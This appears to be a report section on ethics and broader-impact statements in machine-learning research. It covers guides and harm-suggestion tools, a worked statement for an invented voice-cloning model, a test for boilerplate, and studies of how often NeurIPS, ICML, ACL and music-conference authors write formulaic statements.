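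Brent Hecht, who led the 2018 proposal, wrote the other guide. His suggestions were more general, and the main one was to start writing early, while the project can still be changed. This was hard to follow in 2020, because many projects were already far along when NeurIPS announced the requirement. Nanayakkara and colleagues found that most statements read as if the authors had written them after finishing the work.

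Hecht also advised reviewers, in comments Hullman quotes, to judge how rigorously authors disclosed the impacts of their work, not the impacts themselves, and to be tolerant while standards were still developing. Hecht added that NeurIPS leaders should probably address this directly. Reviewers who did not follow the link could easily have come up with a different standard.

It is hard to know how much either guide helped, because neither Nanayakkara and colleagues nor Ashurst and colleagues compared authors who had read a guide with authors who had not.

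### Tools that suggest possible harms

A guide gives limited help to authors who cannot think of anything that might go wrong. Several groups have built tools to give them ideas. Some are decks of cards, such as Responsible & Inclusive Cards, which one group developed through workshops with people who build technology in industry. In the Timelines activity, participants start from news headlines and make up stories about how a technology might turn out.

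Wesley Deng, Solon Barocas and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan reviewed these tools in *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* and observed that few of those meant for researchers were based on evidence about the difficulties researchers face. So they designed their own impact template with the help of 25 industry researchers and 16 people experienced in impact assessment or responsible computing. Fifteen research interns at a large American technology company tried it for a week, and the trial showed both strengths and limitations. Most guidance is tested less than this, but interns at one company are a narrow group, and a template that helps them think may not improve what they publish.

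Other tools use language models. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025; "RAI" means "responsible AI") describes one called AHA!, which generates short stories about how a proposed system might harm people. A story about a grandmother who sends money to a caller with her grandson's voice may be easier to take seriously, and harder to forget, than a category like "privacy".

Karamolegkou and colleagues gave ethics statements to four small open language models (versions of Gemma, Llama, Mixtral and Qwen) and asked each model to list the concerns raised. They then scored how similar the lists were in meaning to those of human annotators. The models scored between 0.81 and 0.83 when they could use their own words, and between 0.81 and 0.87 when they chose from a fixed list. This kind of score tends to be fairly high even for loosely related phrases, so the results are weaker than they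 look.

The models' mistakes are more informative. In one statement, the authors wrote that they foresaw no significant harm and that their work helped protect users' privacy. Only Gemma correctly reported no concerns. Llama listed "significant harm" as a concern, and the other two listed privacy or personal data. The models also tended to list more concerns than the annotators, though Karamolegkou and colleagues saw no irrelevant or made-up answers.

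These results are from 2024, and today's models are far more capable, so they would probably handle the word "not" correctly. The test also measured how well models find concerns that authors have already written down, which is easier than thinking of new ones. Listing too many harms is a fairly minor fault in a tool that suggests them, because an author can quickly cross out the irrelevant ones and may see a relevant one they would have missed.

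Authors can also consult people outside the laboratory. Karamolegkou and colleagues found that impersonation came up more often in their survey than in researchers' ethics statements, so a few such conversations might have alerted the voice researchers to their most important topic. Prunkl and colleagues report that in the British experiment with nanoscience researchers, the applicants who engaged most with larger impacts had involved specialists from other disciplines.

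Barnett and colleagues recommend starting with harms that others in the same field have already listed. For music and audio, their list includes copyright infringement, lost work for artists, impersonation, privacy, scraped data and climate impact. In the interactive guide they plan, authors would answer questions, such as whether they used training data, and then see the harms that might follow. Barnett and colleagues want authors to pick the harms that apply and explain how their own work contributes to them or guards against them, rather than copy the list into the paper.

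Authors close to a deadline may be tempted to use a language model to write the whole statement, not just to suggest harms. The model would probably produce fluent paragraphs about deepfakes and fairness. But the authors would still have to supply the facts a reader most needs: whether they asked the speakers for permission, what they tested and what they intend to release.

### A statement for the voice-cloning model

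Here is a formulaic statement for the invented voice model:

> This work may benefit people who have lost the ability to speak, as well as the entertainment industry. At the same time, malicious actors could misuse the technology, for example to create deepfakes. If the system fails, it could produce low-quality audio. The training data may contain biases. We encourage practitioners to use the model responsibly.

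The researchers responded to all four of the 2020 prompts in 56 words, and every sentence is true. But they could have written the statement before they started the project, and another group could use it unchanged for a different speech model.

To improve the statement, the researchers could first work out who is affected. The formulaic version mentions the "malicious actors" but none of their victims. At least three groups are affected: the people whose voices someone might copy, the people who might believe the copy, and the 31,000 speakers in the training data. The researchers could then consider the three situations in the NeurIPS checklist. If the model works as intended, it still relies on recordings from people who never agreed to this use. If it gives wrong results, patients with unusual accents may get a voice that does not sound like theirs. If someone misuses it, a relative of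 the person whose voice was copied may lose money.

Researchers then need to describe how the model could lead to the harm. "Create deepfakes" could mean a joke, a fake political speech or a fraudulent phone call, and a reader would respond to each differently. The researchers might explain that a caller could take ten seconds of someone's speech from a video, type a message and have the model read it aloud in that person's voice. A phone company or bank can then look for a step to interrupt.

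A plausible path to harm needs evidence. Jessica Hullman recalls that many of the NeurIPS statements she helped to study used words such as "privacy" or "fairness" without really engaging with existing research. The voice researchers could cite reports of fraud with cloned voices and run their own tests. Suppose they play copied voices to 40 listeners, who take 61% of them for the real speaker. The listeners don't know the speakers, so the result doesn't show how often a mother would be fooled. Suppose the researchers also try a program that detects synthetic speech, and it catches 83% of the copies, but only 52% after they reduce the sound to telephone quality.

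The sentence about "practitioners" doesn't identify who in particular should act. Nanayakkara and colleagues found that 22 of the 300 statements they studied recommended some action without making clear who should take it. A better statement reports what the researchers themselves have done, such as deciding to share the trained model only with clinics that make synthetic voices for patients and to delete recordings on request.

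They must also take care not to turn this into a defence of their conduct. Barnett and colleagues criticise a music-generation paper whose authors scraped roughly 50,000 songs from Spotify. The authors openly described how they got the data, but used their ethics statement to argue that this was legal and did not discuss what it might mean for musicians. Barnett and colleagues preferred a statement in which the authors explained that training mostly on Western music would push their model towards Western rules of composition. The voice researchers may have a good legal argument for scraping podcasts, but the speakers would still want to know that it happened.

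Finally, the researchers should acknowledge the risks that their precautions do not remove. For example, if they delete a recording from the dataset, a model already trained on it keeps what it learned. Withholding the model does not help much if other people can build their own.

### Estimating the energy

The researchers can estimate the electricity for training with a formula from Barnett and colleagues: the number of graphics processors (GPUs), multiplied by the power of each one in watts and by the hours of training. The voice model trained on 8 GPUs at 400 watts each for 120 hours:

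8 × 400 watts × 120 hours = 384,000 watt-hours, or 384 kilowatt-hours (kWh)

The final run used roughly 384 kWh, about what an average American home uses in two weeks. This estimate assumes that the GPUs always ran at full power, and it leaves out cooling, the rest of the computer, and any earlier experiments. If those experiments took another 2,400 GPU-hours, they used a further 960 kWh, two and a half times as much as the final run. An author who reports only the final run will greatly understate the project's energy use.

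For comparison, *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* used at most two GPU-hours, which would come to 0.8 kWh at the same power. Neither project will noticeably affect the climate by itself, but somebody can add up the numbers if they are published. Barnett and colleagues found no mention of environmental impact in any of the 25 prominent music papers they surveyed.

The calculation also helps readers judge the decision to withhold the model. Training took eight GPUs 120 hours, which is five days on equipment that many companies and universities own. Anyone with that equipment who can follow the paper could train a similar model within a week, so withholding the original protects people less than it seems to.

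### The improved version

With these details, the researchers could write:

> We trained the model on 40,000 hours of podcasts and videos by about 31,000 speakers. We did not ask them for permission and cannot contact most of them. Anyone with ten seconds of a person's speech could use the model to imitate that person on the phone, for example to ask a relative for money. In our test, 40 listeners mistook 61% of copies for the real speaker. They did not know the speakers, so relatives may be harder to fool. A detector caught 83% of copies, but only 52% at telephone quality. We are therefore sharing the trained model only with clinics that make synthetic voices for patients who are losing their speech. This gives limited protection, because another group could follow our paper and train a similar model in five days on eight GPUs. Speakers can ask us to delete their recordings, but this will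 not remove what the model has already learned from them. Our final training run used about 384 kWh of electricity, and earlier experiments about 960 kWh. We did not test whether the model copies some accents better than others.

This is 190 words, one fewer than the example NeurIPS gave its authors in 2020. The researchers left out voice actors, who could lose work to the model, and a reader might fairly object.

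The improved version is more than three times as long as the formulaic one, so it may seem to have an unfair advantage. But the researchers could also manage with very little space:

> We did not ask the 31,000 speakers in our training data for permission. A caller could use the model to imitate someone from ten seconds of their speech. A detector missed 48% of the imitations at telephone quality. We are sharing the model only with clinics, but another group could train a similar one in five days.

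That is 55 words, one fewer than the formulaic statement, and it would still tell a bank's security team something they could use.

The more useful statement takes little extra writing, but somebody had to recruit 40 listeners and run the detector twice, and nobody can do that on the night of the deadline. This is the best argument for Hecht's advice to start early, since authors who draft the statement before the experiments can see which tests they will need. Authors who start late can still write "We did not test whether detectors recognise the copies at telephone quality," which at least gives the next group an experiment to run.

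Specific statements carry some risks that vague ones avoid. A fraudster could learn from the paper that detectors work poorly over the phone. The researchers can reduce this risk by reporting the result but sharing the exact settings that fooled the detector only with its developers. A reviewer could also object to the sentence about permission. If the researchers had written only "The training data may contain biases," the reviewer might never have thought to ask about permission.

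## What counts as boilerplate

Boilerplate is text that meets a venue's requirement but would fit many other papers equally well, so the reader learns almost nothing about the paper it appears in. The formulaic statement for the voice-cloning model is an example, because it would suit almost any other paper on synthetic speech. The definition depends on the text rather than the author's effort, so someone can think carefully about a paper's consequences and still write boilerplate.

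### A test for boilerplate

An ethics statement is probably boilerplate if it could be moved to another paper in the same field without being false or odd there. ICML has a similar standard for the lay summaries that authors write for the general public after their papers are accepted. In its 2026 guidance, it warns authors not to be so general that their summary "could be any other paper at ICML". Its invented example describes satellite imaging systems that monitor methane in remote places, which would not fit a paper on translation.

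Whether a sentence would fit equally well in another paper depends on which paper the reader picks. A warning about deepfakes would look odd in a paper on weather forecasting, but that shows only that the warning suits its field. A better comparison for the voice model is another speech paper that uses different data. But if two groups train on recordings of the same 31,000 people, both can truthfully write that they did not ask for permission, and the sentence is informative in both papers.

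Authors can make a general statement look specific by inserting the name of their method. "Our ten-second voice-cloning method could be misused" adds very little to "Our method could be misused." A statement is still boilerplate if changing only the method and task it names would make it fit another paper.

Testing each sentence separately helps, because many statements mix stock phrases with facts. Boilerplate is also a matter of degree, since a sentence might fit five other papers or five thousand.

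### Statements that are easy to confuse with boilerplate

The voice researchers might write any of these sentences:

| Sentence | Would it fit another speech paper? | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious actors could misuse the technology." | Yes | Boilerplate |
| "We did not ask the 31,000 speakers for permission." | No | Short but specific |
| "All 31,000 speakers gave us permission." | No | False |
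| "We removed the speakers' names from every file." | Only if the other group did the same | Evasive, if the authors use it to avoid the question of permission |
| "Our university's review board approved the listening test (protocol 24-117)." | The wording would, but the number would not | Standardised for good reason |

The second sentence is only nine words long, but it contains information the speakers would want. The third is worse than boilerplate because it is misleading, although a journalist could disprove it by finding one speaker who never agreed.

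The evasive sentence is the hardest to catch. It is true and fairly specific, so a statement containing it can pass the test and still be bad. A reader has to notice that the sentence answers a question about names when the more important question was about consent.

Standard wording is useful when readers need to find and check the same fact in many papers. If papers report ethics approval in the same way, an editor can search for the name of the review board and ask the university about the protocol number.

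### Seven kinds of boilerplate

The simplest kind of boilerplate is the opt-out, in which authors write only that an ethics discussion does not apply. The ethics section of *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* says the authors believe their study raises no ethical concerns, but it isn't an opt-out because it goes on to say more.

Authors can also copy a sentence the venue has written for them. The best-known example is ICML's.

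A bare assurance that a paper follows an ethics code doesn't tell readers what the authors did to follow it. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* answers the NeurIPS checklist's question about the conference's Code of Ethics by describing the work as a machine-learning study that "fully complies" with the code. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) also answers in one sentence, but readers can check its claims that the study used synthetic data and MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and released no high-risk model or dataset.

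Some ethics statements mention only an institutional review board (IRB). *RamanBench* (Koddenbrock, Lange and colleagues, 2026) states in its checklist that "No IRB approval was required." This is a normal answer to a question about IRB approval, and the paper discusses consequences elsewhere. If it were the whole ethics statement, readers would learn nothing about what might happen when other people use the work.

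Another kind of boilerplate is a list of harms with no explanation. *MLE Agents* gives such a list in its checklist answer, though it admits this. The answer mentions unequal effects on users, for example, but doesn't say which users would be worse off.

Authors may also write ethics statements to protect themselves from criticism. In the theory paper on transformers, the authors concede that people could misuse more capable reasoning models, but add that "any path to such misuse is indirect". Their argument is decent, since they studied a number game and released only research code. But many other theorists could write the same clause, and it does more to reassure a reviewer than to warn anyone.

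Finally, authors sometimes just repeat the venue's guidelines. Fang, Tan and Hooker (2025), in *Statistical Inference for Gradient Boosting Regression*, state that they have reviewed the NeurIPS code of ethics and "will preserve anonymity", which the instructions printed under the question tell authors to do. The promise presumably made sense at submission, but it also appears in the public version, which names the authors.

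### The ICML sentence

ICML still offers its ready-made two-sentence text in its 2026 call for papers. The first sentence is "This paper presents work whose goal is to advance the field of machine learning." In the second, the authors state that their work has many potential consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here".

ICML lets authors use its suggested statement word for word if the consequences of their work are "well established when advancing the field of machine learning". The statement is boilerplate by design, because ICML needed wording that would fit many papers.

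The ICML text spares theorists from writing empty prose. Without it, someone publishing an optimisation proof might feel obliged to explain that faster training could help doctors and climate scientists but also criminals. Nobody would learn anything from this, but reviewers would still have to read it. They can recognise the ICML text at a glance and skip it. The text is also fairly honest, since authors who use it admit that their work may have consequences.

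ICML officially accepts a stock statement, and authors who use it don't have to give a reason. The drawback is that readers can't tell whether a group considered several harms and dismissed them or just pasted in the text. ICML advises authors to think before using the statement, but it can't check whether they did.

The condition for using the text is also vague. Fraud with cloned voices is a well-established consequence of progress in machine learning, so the voice researchers could argue that they need not highlight it. ICML presumably meant the general effects of a slightly better algorithm, not every known harm, but an author who wants to avoid the subject could choose the broader reading.

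Even a fixed sentence can carry some information if authors use it selectively. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 papers raise a specific ethical concern. If every author uses the ICML text, a reader who sees it learns nothing, because the chance that the paper raises a concern is still 10%. Now suppose that the authors of 50 of those 100 papers write about their concern instead, while everyone else uses the text. It then appears in 950 papers, 50 of which raise a concern:

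50 ÷ 950 ≈ 5%

The reader can now be somewhat more confident that a paper with the ICML text raises no specific concern. If 90 of the 100 papers described their concern instead, the chance that a paper with the text raises one would fall to 10 in 910, or about 1%. The value of the text therefore depends almost entirely on whether authors with something to report avoid using it.

### Hard cases from NeurIPS checklists

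NeurIPS asks authors for a reason if they answer "no" or "not applicable" to its question about broader impacts. These reasons make the answers more informative than the ICML text, but also harder to classify.

Fang and colleagues work on gradient boosting, a method that makes predictions by combining many small decision trees. They show how to calculate the uncertainty of those predictions and how to test which variables matter. They answer "not applicable", saying their work is foundational, has no specific application, and has no clear path to harms or benefits "tied exclusively to our contributions".

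This answer would fit many statistics papers with another method's name in place of "gradient boosting", so by the test it is boilerplate or close to it. But it may also be the right answer, since NeurIPS does not ask authors to discuss remote harms. If thousands of papers have the same weak connection to any harm, honest statements about them will look alike. A venue that required each author to write something original would mostly get speculation.

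Someone could still dispute Fang and colleagues' reason. "Exclusively" sets a very high bar, since hardly any harm comes from one paper alone. They also acknowledge, in their answer about limitations, that their guarantees rest on strong assumptions, which may not hold in practice. If they don't, the method could understate its uncertainty, and a lender might trust a prediction too much. A sentence about this would have been more specific, though a statistician would probably look for it under limitations.

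Two of the same researchers, Tan and Hooker, also worked on the paper by Rudoler and colleagues, which presents a way to estimate how the training process pushes a neural network towards simpler solutions. The group again answers "not applicable", but explains why more frankly. They write that the paper discusses practical benefits but not harms, and that their method could speed up the development of neural networks and therefore "shares the many risks of advancing AI", none of them specific to this work.

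This explanation is close to the ICML text with a reason added, and it would fit many other papers on how neural networks learn. It is also a reasonable description of the work, and more informative than the checklist answer, "not applicable". NeurIPS defines that answer as meaning that the work has no societal impact, so "no" would have been more accurate because the explanation describes some.

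RamanBench is harder to classify. In Raman spectroscopy, researchers shine a laser at a sample and identify its molecules from how the light scatters. Koddenbrock and colleagues combined 77 public datasets of such measurements to compare 28 models. Their impact statement describes specific benefits, such as better disease detection and safer control of industrial processes. On harm, they write only that they are "not aware of significant negative societal consequences specific to this work".

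The sentence about harm could go into almost any paper that introduces a benchmark. It would be hard to fault if the benchmark were only about identifying minerals, but about a third of the measurements are medical. Half of the datasets contain 235 measurements or fewer. A clinic might see a model at the top of the rankings and assume it is ready for patients, even though researchers had tested it on very few samples. Koddenbrock and colleagues could have warned against this, especially since they found that no model was best on every dataset.

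Their checklist also includes the more doubtful claim that the benchmark contains no sensitive personal data. In their answer about licences, they mention three datasets of saliva measurements for COVID-19, Alzheimer's disease and Parkinson's disease. These measurements may well be impossible to trace to individual patients, but the checklist gives no explanation of why. Their claim that the paper involves no research with human subjects is easier to defend for the saliva data, which came from an earlier study.

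Koddenbrock and colleagues were generally careful. They reported licence information for all 77 datasets and contacted the creators of the saliva data when they could not find a licence. But "no sensitive personal data" is true of so many machine-learning papers that authors can easily write it without checking their own. Boilerplate can therefore be false, so authors should also check whether a stock sentence is true of their own paper.

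The theory paper on transformers gives a much more specific warning, that somebody might rely on its mathematical bounds instead of a proper test. It adds that the bounds depend on certain assumptions and were evaluated only on Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers to reach a target. This warning would fit a few other papers that prove limits on what a type of model can do, but even there the details would have to change. It is not boilerplate, although the same answer also contains the stock sentence about misuse and the defence against it.

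The warning is easy to miss because it appears only in the checklist, near the end of the paper. The conclusion has a paragraph labelled "Broader impact", but that paragraph is about how to design models and mentions no harm. An engineer who stopped reading there would miss the most useful sentence about the paper's consequences.

### Statements written by a language model

A statement written by a language model is not boilerplate if it is specific to the paper. Suppose the voice researchers give a model their results, and it writes that a detector missed 48% of the copied voices at telephone quality. That sentence would be false in most other papers. ICML allows authors to use language models for writing but holds them fully responsible for the content. NeurIPS does not require authors to declare a model they used only for writing, editing or formatting, so readers often cannot tell who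 wrote a statement.

Language models expose a weakness in the test because they are good at adapting a general worry to a particular paper. From a short description of RamanBench, a model could write that "a screening tool trained on saliva from a small number of patients could miss Parkinson's disease in groups that the data does not represent". The sentence would be odd in most other spectroscopy papers, so it passes the test, even though the model had no information about the patients.

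A useful test for an ethics statement is whether somebody could have written it from the paper's abstract alone. If so, it may still alert a lay reader to a danger, but it has none of the inside knowledge that is the main reason for asking authors to write one. A language model drafting the statement might also invent a specific detail, such as a test with 40 listeners that never took place. That would be much worse than boilerplate because it would be false.

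How much it matters that a language model wrote an ethics statement depends on what the venue wants from it. Accurate text informs readers equally well whoever wrote it, but using a model can defeat the aim of making authors think. A detailed statement used to be reasonable evidence that somebody had spent time on the question, and an author can now generate one in seconds. An author who argues with a model's draft, removes the harms that don't apply and runs a suggested test may think harder than someone who writes alone, but readers can't tell from the finished statement whether that happened.

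## How common formulaic statements are, and why authors write them

Researchers have counted easily recognised features of ethics statements, such as opt-outs, disclaimers, empty answers and identical wording. Each count catches only some of the boilerplate, and the results range from less than 1% of statements to about two-thirds, depending mostly on what the researchers looked for. Nobody seems to have checked a large sample to see how many statements would fit another paper equally well.

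### Every statement from one conference

The largest study covers NeurIPS 2020. Ashurst and colleagues used software to extract the broader impact section from all 1,898 papers on the conference's website. They matched each section with its authors' institutions and countries, and with the subject area the authors chose at submission.

The median statement was 138 words long. The mean was higher, at 169 words, because of a few very long statements. The longest, at 4,337 words, is in the paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year. It discusses misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some of the paper's authors worked mainly on that analysis. The shortest statements consist of the words "Not applicable".

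Ashurst and colleagues assumed that anyone who wrote more than 60 words had not opted out. They sorted the 361 shorter statements by hand and counted 185 opt-outs, or 10% of all papers. Of the shorter statements, 74 were ambiguous. In one, the authors wrote that their method "brings risk" but did not elaborate. Ashurst and colleagues counted 45 of the ambiguous statements as opt-outs. The share would have been 7% if they had counted none and 11% if they had counted all, so these judgements make little difference. The 60-word cut-off could matter more, since an author can easily take 80 words to explain that a paper has no consequences.

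Opt-outs depended heavily on the subject:

| Subject area | Papers | Opted out | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 195 | 25% | 117 words |
| Optimisation | 125 | 24% | 118 words |
| Applications | 283 | 2% | 203 words |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 77 | 1% | 211 words |

If authors had opted out mainly because they couldn't be bothered, the rates would probably be more even. The pattern suggests that many of them had little to report, as in the invented example of the optimisation proof.

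Three-quarters of the theorists wrote a statement, although NeurIPS had told them they didn't need to. Ashurst and colleagues take this as a sign of engagement, but it may also reflect caution. A theorist who isn't sure that a reviewer will accept "not applicable" can add a hundred words of boilerplate about the benefits of better algorithms.

Ashurst and colleagues also tested whether authors favored positive language. They took synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and counted how often authors used them without a "no" or "not". The average statement used synonyms of "positive" 4.6 times and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. It used words for strengths 1.3 times and words for limitations 0.6 times.

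### What length and word counts cannot show

The two short statements for the invented voice-cloning model are almost the same length, but only one contains anything useful to a bank. Both are under 60 words, so Ashurst and colleagues would have read them and presumably counted both as attempts.

Length is slightly better evidence at the extremes. A two-word statement can't explain much, and few people write 4,337 words without some thought. But most statements are between those extremes, and a long one may only repeat the same warning about bias for several groups of users.

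The word counts have a similar problem. "A caller could imitate your daughter and ask you for money" is a clear warning, but the counts miss it because it contains no synonym of "negative". "Our work may have positive and negative impacts" counts as both positive and negative, although it doesn't name any impact. Ashurst and colleagues call their counts a crude proxy and point out that an author who mentions healthcare may mean it as a benefit without using a positive word. NeurIPS had asked for both positive and negative outcomes, so some of the matches probably come from authors repeating the question. Nanayakkara and colleagues provide better evidence of a tilt towards benefits. They read 300 of the same statements and found that some authors left out harms or mentioned them only briefly.

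Reading the text is slower but catches more. Karamolegkou and colleagues found disclaimers in two-thirds of the 2023 ethics statements they read from language-processing papers. That figure is an upper limit on one kind of boilerplate, because many authors followed the disclaimer with something useful. Their finding that more than a third of papers raised no concern at all is more informative. Ethics sections were optional in that field, and only about a fifth of the roughly 8,000 papers they searched had one. A large minority of the people who chose to write a section therefore used it to report that there was nothing to discuss.

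### Optional and required statements in music research

Barnett and colleagues read ethics statements from two music research conferences with different rules and from a set of well-known papers. Their sample allows a comparison of optional and required statements within one field.

The conference of the International Society for Music Information Retrieval (ISMIR), which covers the analysis and generation of music by computer, lets authors add an extra page on ethics. In 2024, 37 of its 133 papers included one. Six of these reported only that an institutional review board had approved the project. Two more either stated that the authors saw no ethical issue or only described who owned the data. The other 29 discussed at least one possible ethical implication.

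NIME, the conference on new musical instruments, requires an ethics statement. Barnett and colleagues searched its 2024 and 2025 proceedings for papers that mention artificial intelligence, machine learning or neural networks, and found statements in 49 of 50. Many were a single paragraph that followed the exact wording of the guidelines, though they do not say how many. The more thoughtful statements tended to come from people who work closely with artists or from people who build physical instruments, who wrote about materials and sustainability.

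NIME is weaker evidence than it first appears that requiring ethics statements produces boilerplate. The guidelines that authors followed cover sources of funding, conflicts of interest, informed consent and the welfare of any animals. They do not cover what might happen when other people use the work, except perhaps in a closing phrase about "any other information or context", so an author who reports a grant and a consent form has followed them. NIME authors also often discuss ethics elsewhere in the paper, where a count of ethics sections would miss it.

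For the well-known papers, Barnett and colleagues started with 16 music-generation models that other researchers had assessed for openness and added nine that they considered influential or representative of the best methods. Thirteen of the 25 papers had some form of ethics statement. Because the group was hand-picked, the share is weak evidence about music research in general.

| Papers | Rule | With a statement | Median length |
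|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | Required | All 1,898 | 138 words |
| ISMIR 2024 | Optional extra page | 37 of 133 | 148 words |
| NIME 2024 and 2025, AI papers | Required | 49 of 50 | Not reported |
| Well-known music papers | Various | 13 of 25 | 147 words |

The median lengths are very close. Authors who write a statement seem to write roughly one paragraph, whether or not the venue requires one and however much space it allows.

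A requirement can still produce a larger number of useful statements, because many more people write one. At ISMIR, about 22 in every 100 papers discussed ethical implications. At NeurIPS, about 90 in every 100 made some attempt. If only a quarter of those attempts had substance, NeurIPS would have got about as many useful statements per 100 papers as ISMIR did. But NeurIPS readers would have to get through 68 empty statements to find the 22 useful ones, whereas almost four in five statements at ISMIR were at least on the subject. The comparison is rough, since every ISMIR paper is about music and many NeurIPS papers are about mathematics.

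Probably only a few researchers would have written about ethics without a special section. Barnett and colleagues cite an earlier review in which fewer than 10% of papers on generative audio discussed any possible negative impact.

### When a section becomes compulsory

Evidence from one community that moved from an optional rule to a compulsory one would be more convincing. Natural language processing made this change, though for limitations sections rather than ethics statements. EMNLP made the section compulsory in 2022, and ACL followed in 2023. *What Limits Us?* (Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues, 2026) collected 16,067 limitations sections from the two conferences between 2020 and 2025 and used Gemini, Google's language model, to label the kinds of limitation in each. On a test sample, Gemini's labels differed from the human annotators' labels about as much as the annotators'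 labels differed from one another.

Venues can clearly make authors write a limitations section by requiring one. Before the rule, fewer than 10% of papers had one. At the first conference with the rule, 97.8% did, and by EMNLP 2025 every paper did.

The sections got shorter. At ACL, the median length fell from 191 words in 2021 to 138 in 2023, then barely changed. Over the same period, the average number of kinds of limitation mentioned rose from 2.4 to 2.9. That works out to roughly 78 words per limitation before the rule and 48 after it. Thaeprasit and colleagues describe the newer style as concise and multifaceted, though some readers might see it as just a list.

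The rule may not have caused all of this. Authors who wrote a section voluntarily probably had the most to write about, so the median was likely to fall once everyone else had to write one. Large language models also arrived at almost the same time, and authors had new limitations to report, such as having tested only small models. Thaeprasit and colleagues warn against inferring causation for similar reasons.

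They also found that limitations were similar across the field. When they compared 29 research areas on 40 kinds of limitation, only 32 of the 1,160 combinations differed clearly from the average. This result fits with authors everywhere writing the same few sentences, but the categories are too broad to show that they do. An author who tested only Finnish and an author who tested only small models would both have a "scope limitation", though their sentences would not be interchangeable. The researchers also had to set a strict threshold because they made so many comparisons, so they would have missed smaller differences.

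In 2025, only 90 sections (1.4%) stated no limitation. Some of these presented a limitation as future work, along the lines of "Testing other languages remains an area for future work", without admitting that the study had tested only one.

Limitations are easier to write about than social consequences, because authors know their own experiments. Ethics statements would probably do worse under the same rule.

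### Answers on checklists

A checklist leaves less room for padding, but authors can fill one in without thinking. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed the 23-question checklists from all 3,214 papers at EMNLP 2025. They judged 44.9% of the explanations for "no" answers to be poor or in bad faith because they were very brief or empty. They also found that 53% of authors dismissed the possible risks of their work.

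Jinnath and Zhao treat every such dismissal as surface compliance, which seems too strict. Some language research, such as a study of grammar in a dead language, has hardly any risks, and its authors should be free to say so. But this is unlikely to be true of half the papers at a large conference in 2025.

Their clearest evidence of carelessness is that some checklists contradict themselves, which can be established without any judgement about ethics. The checklist groups specific questions under general ones, and authors who answer "no" to a general question cannot consistently answer "yes" to the questions under it. For example, if they used no human participants, they cannot have described how they paid them. About 6% of the checklists, from more than 190 papers, contained such a contradiction. Others must have been careless without contradicting themselves, so 6% is a minimum.

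Jinnath and Zhao also looked at which parts of a paper authors cited for their answers, and found that the parts cited for ethics were isolated from the bulk of the paper. They see this as a sign that ethics is an afterthought. It may be, but the separation could also reflect ACL Rolling Review's rules, which put the ethics section after the conclusion.

There seems to be no similar tally for NeurIPS, and a simple count of "yes" and "no" answers would be misleading because a "no" can be more informative than a "yes". *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (2025) answers "yes" to the question about whether the paper discusses good and bad effects on society, with the explanation that it has a broader impact statement but the work is mostly theoretical and raises no concern. *Scaling RL to Long Videos* (2025) also answers "yes", then repeats the question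 as a statement, adding only "especially in the resource limited application". *MLE Agents* answers "no" but lists, in its explanation, five risks that the paper does not discuss in detail.

Nobody appears to have published a count of how many ICML authors use the ready-made sentence either. The wording is fixed, so someone could probably count them in an afternoon by searching the published papers.

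### Little time

The best evidence on how authors write the statements is a small survey reported in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*. Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), who worked at Element AI, a company in Montreal, circulated an anonymous questionnaire through email lists, Slack channels and social media. Of the 50 respondents, 37 (74%) had submitted a paper to NeurIPS that year.

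The vast majority of surveyed authors spent less than two hours on the statement, and Ashurst and colleagues report that just under half spent less than one. About 84% wrote it with their co-authors and no outside help. Almost half found it unchallenging, which is a little worrying because experts have found many reasons to think the task is hard.

Authors who spent only two hours on a statement, for a project that may have taken a year, were not necessarily short of time. They had more than three months' notice of the requirement and chose to use the time for other things. One respondent complained of "one more burden" on overworked researchers, while another admitted to not having been "particularly rigorous about it". Theorists often felt that any answer would be speculation, and one respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels."

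The survey's sample was small and self-selected, with 37 respondents for more than 9,000 submissions. The respondents were probably also unusually successful, since most of those who had spent less than an hour on the statement had papers accepted, while NeurIPS accepted only about a fifth of submissions overall. People with no interest in the subject were presumably less likely to answer, so the typical author may have spent even less time than the respondents did.

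### No reward for a better statement

Authors usually find time for tasks they think matter, but more than 75% of the NeurIPS submitters in the survey believed that reviewers ignored the statements, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge them. Abuhamad and Rheault saw no sign that spending extra time on the statement had helped anyone's paper. The roughly six respondents who had sought outside help seemed to have fewer rejections, but Abuhamad and Rheault draw no conclusion from so small a group.

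Ashurst and colleagues came to the same view from the rules. They think the process in many ways encouraged authors to do the minimum, since NeurIPS set no quality standard for statements. Jessica Hullman contrasts this with citations. Authors look for important earlier papers because they know a reviewer may object if they fail to cite one, but they have no such expectation about an impact statement.

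This explanation accounts for the short time authors spend on the statements, the similar length of statements under different rules, and the contradictions in the EMNLP checklists, which authors could have found in five minutes if they had expected anyone to check.

Rewards can also encourage formulaic answers. Jinnath and Zhao cite an earlier analysis of 10,405 submissions to language-processing conferences, in which papers with more "yes" answers on a reproducibility checklist were accepted more often. The answers themselves may not have affected acceptance, since careful researchers probably write better papers and can also honestly tick more boxes. But an author who hears about the result has a reason to tick "yes". Some authors in that analysis gave the same answer to every question.

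Grant applications carry the same danger on a larger scale. A persuasive passage on broader impacts can help win money, and funders mostly ask about benefits, so applicants have little reason to mention harm.

### The risk of admitting harm

An honest statement might go unrewarded and even count against a paper. The voice researchers could have their paper rejected if they admitted that they never asked 31,000 people for permission.

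The survey offers only modest support for fear of reviewers as a general explanation. People who think reviewers ignore the statements have little reason to fear those reviewers. And 43% of the submitters were confident or very confident that their statement met the requirement, even though hardly any knew how reviewers would judge it. Indifference seems to have been more common than fear. The risk in 2020 was also small, since NeurIPS rejected only four papers on ethical grounds.

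The overall figures don't separate out the authors for whom disclosure is risky. Someone who proves an optimisation result has no ethical problem to disclose, but someone who uses scraped voices or faces does, and readers most need the statements from this second group. Fear of disclosure could therefore do more damage than lack of time, even if the fear affects one paper in twenty and lack of time affects them all.

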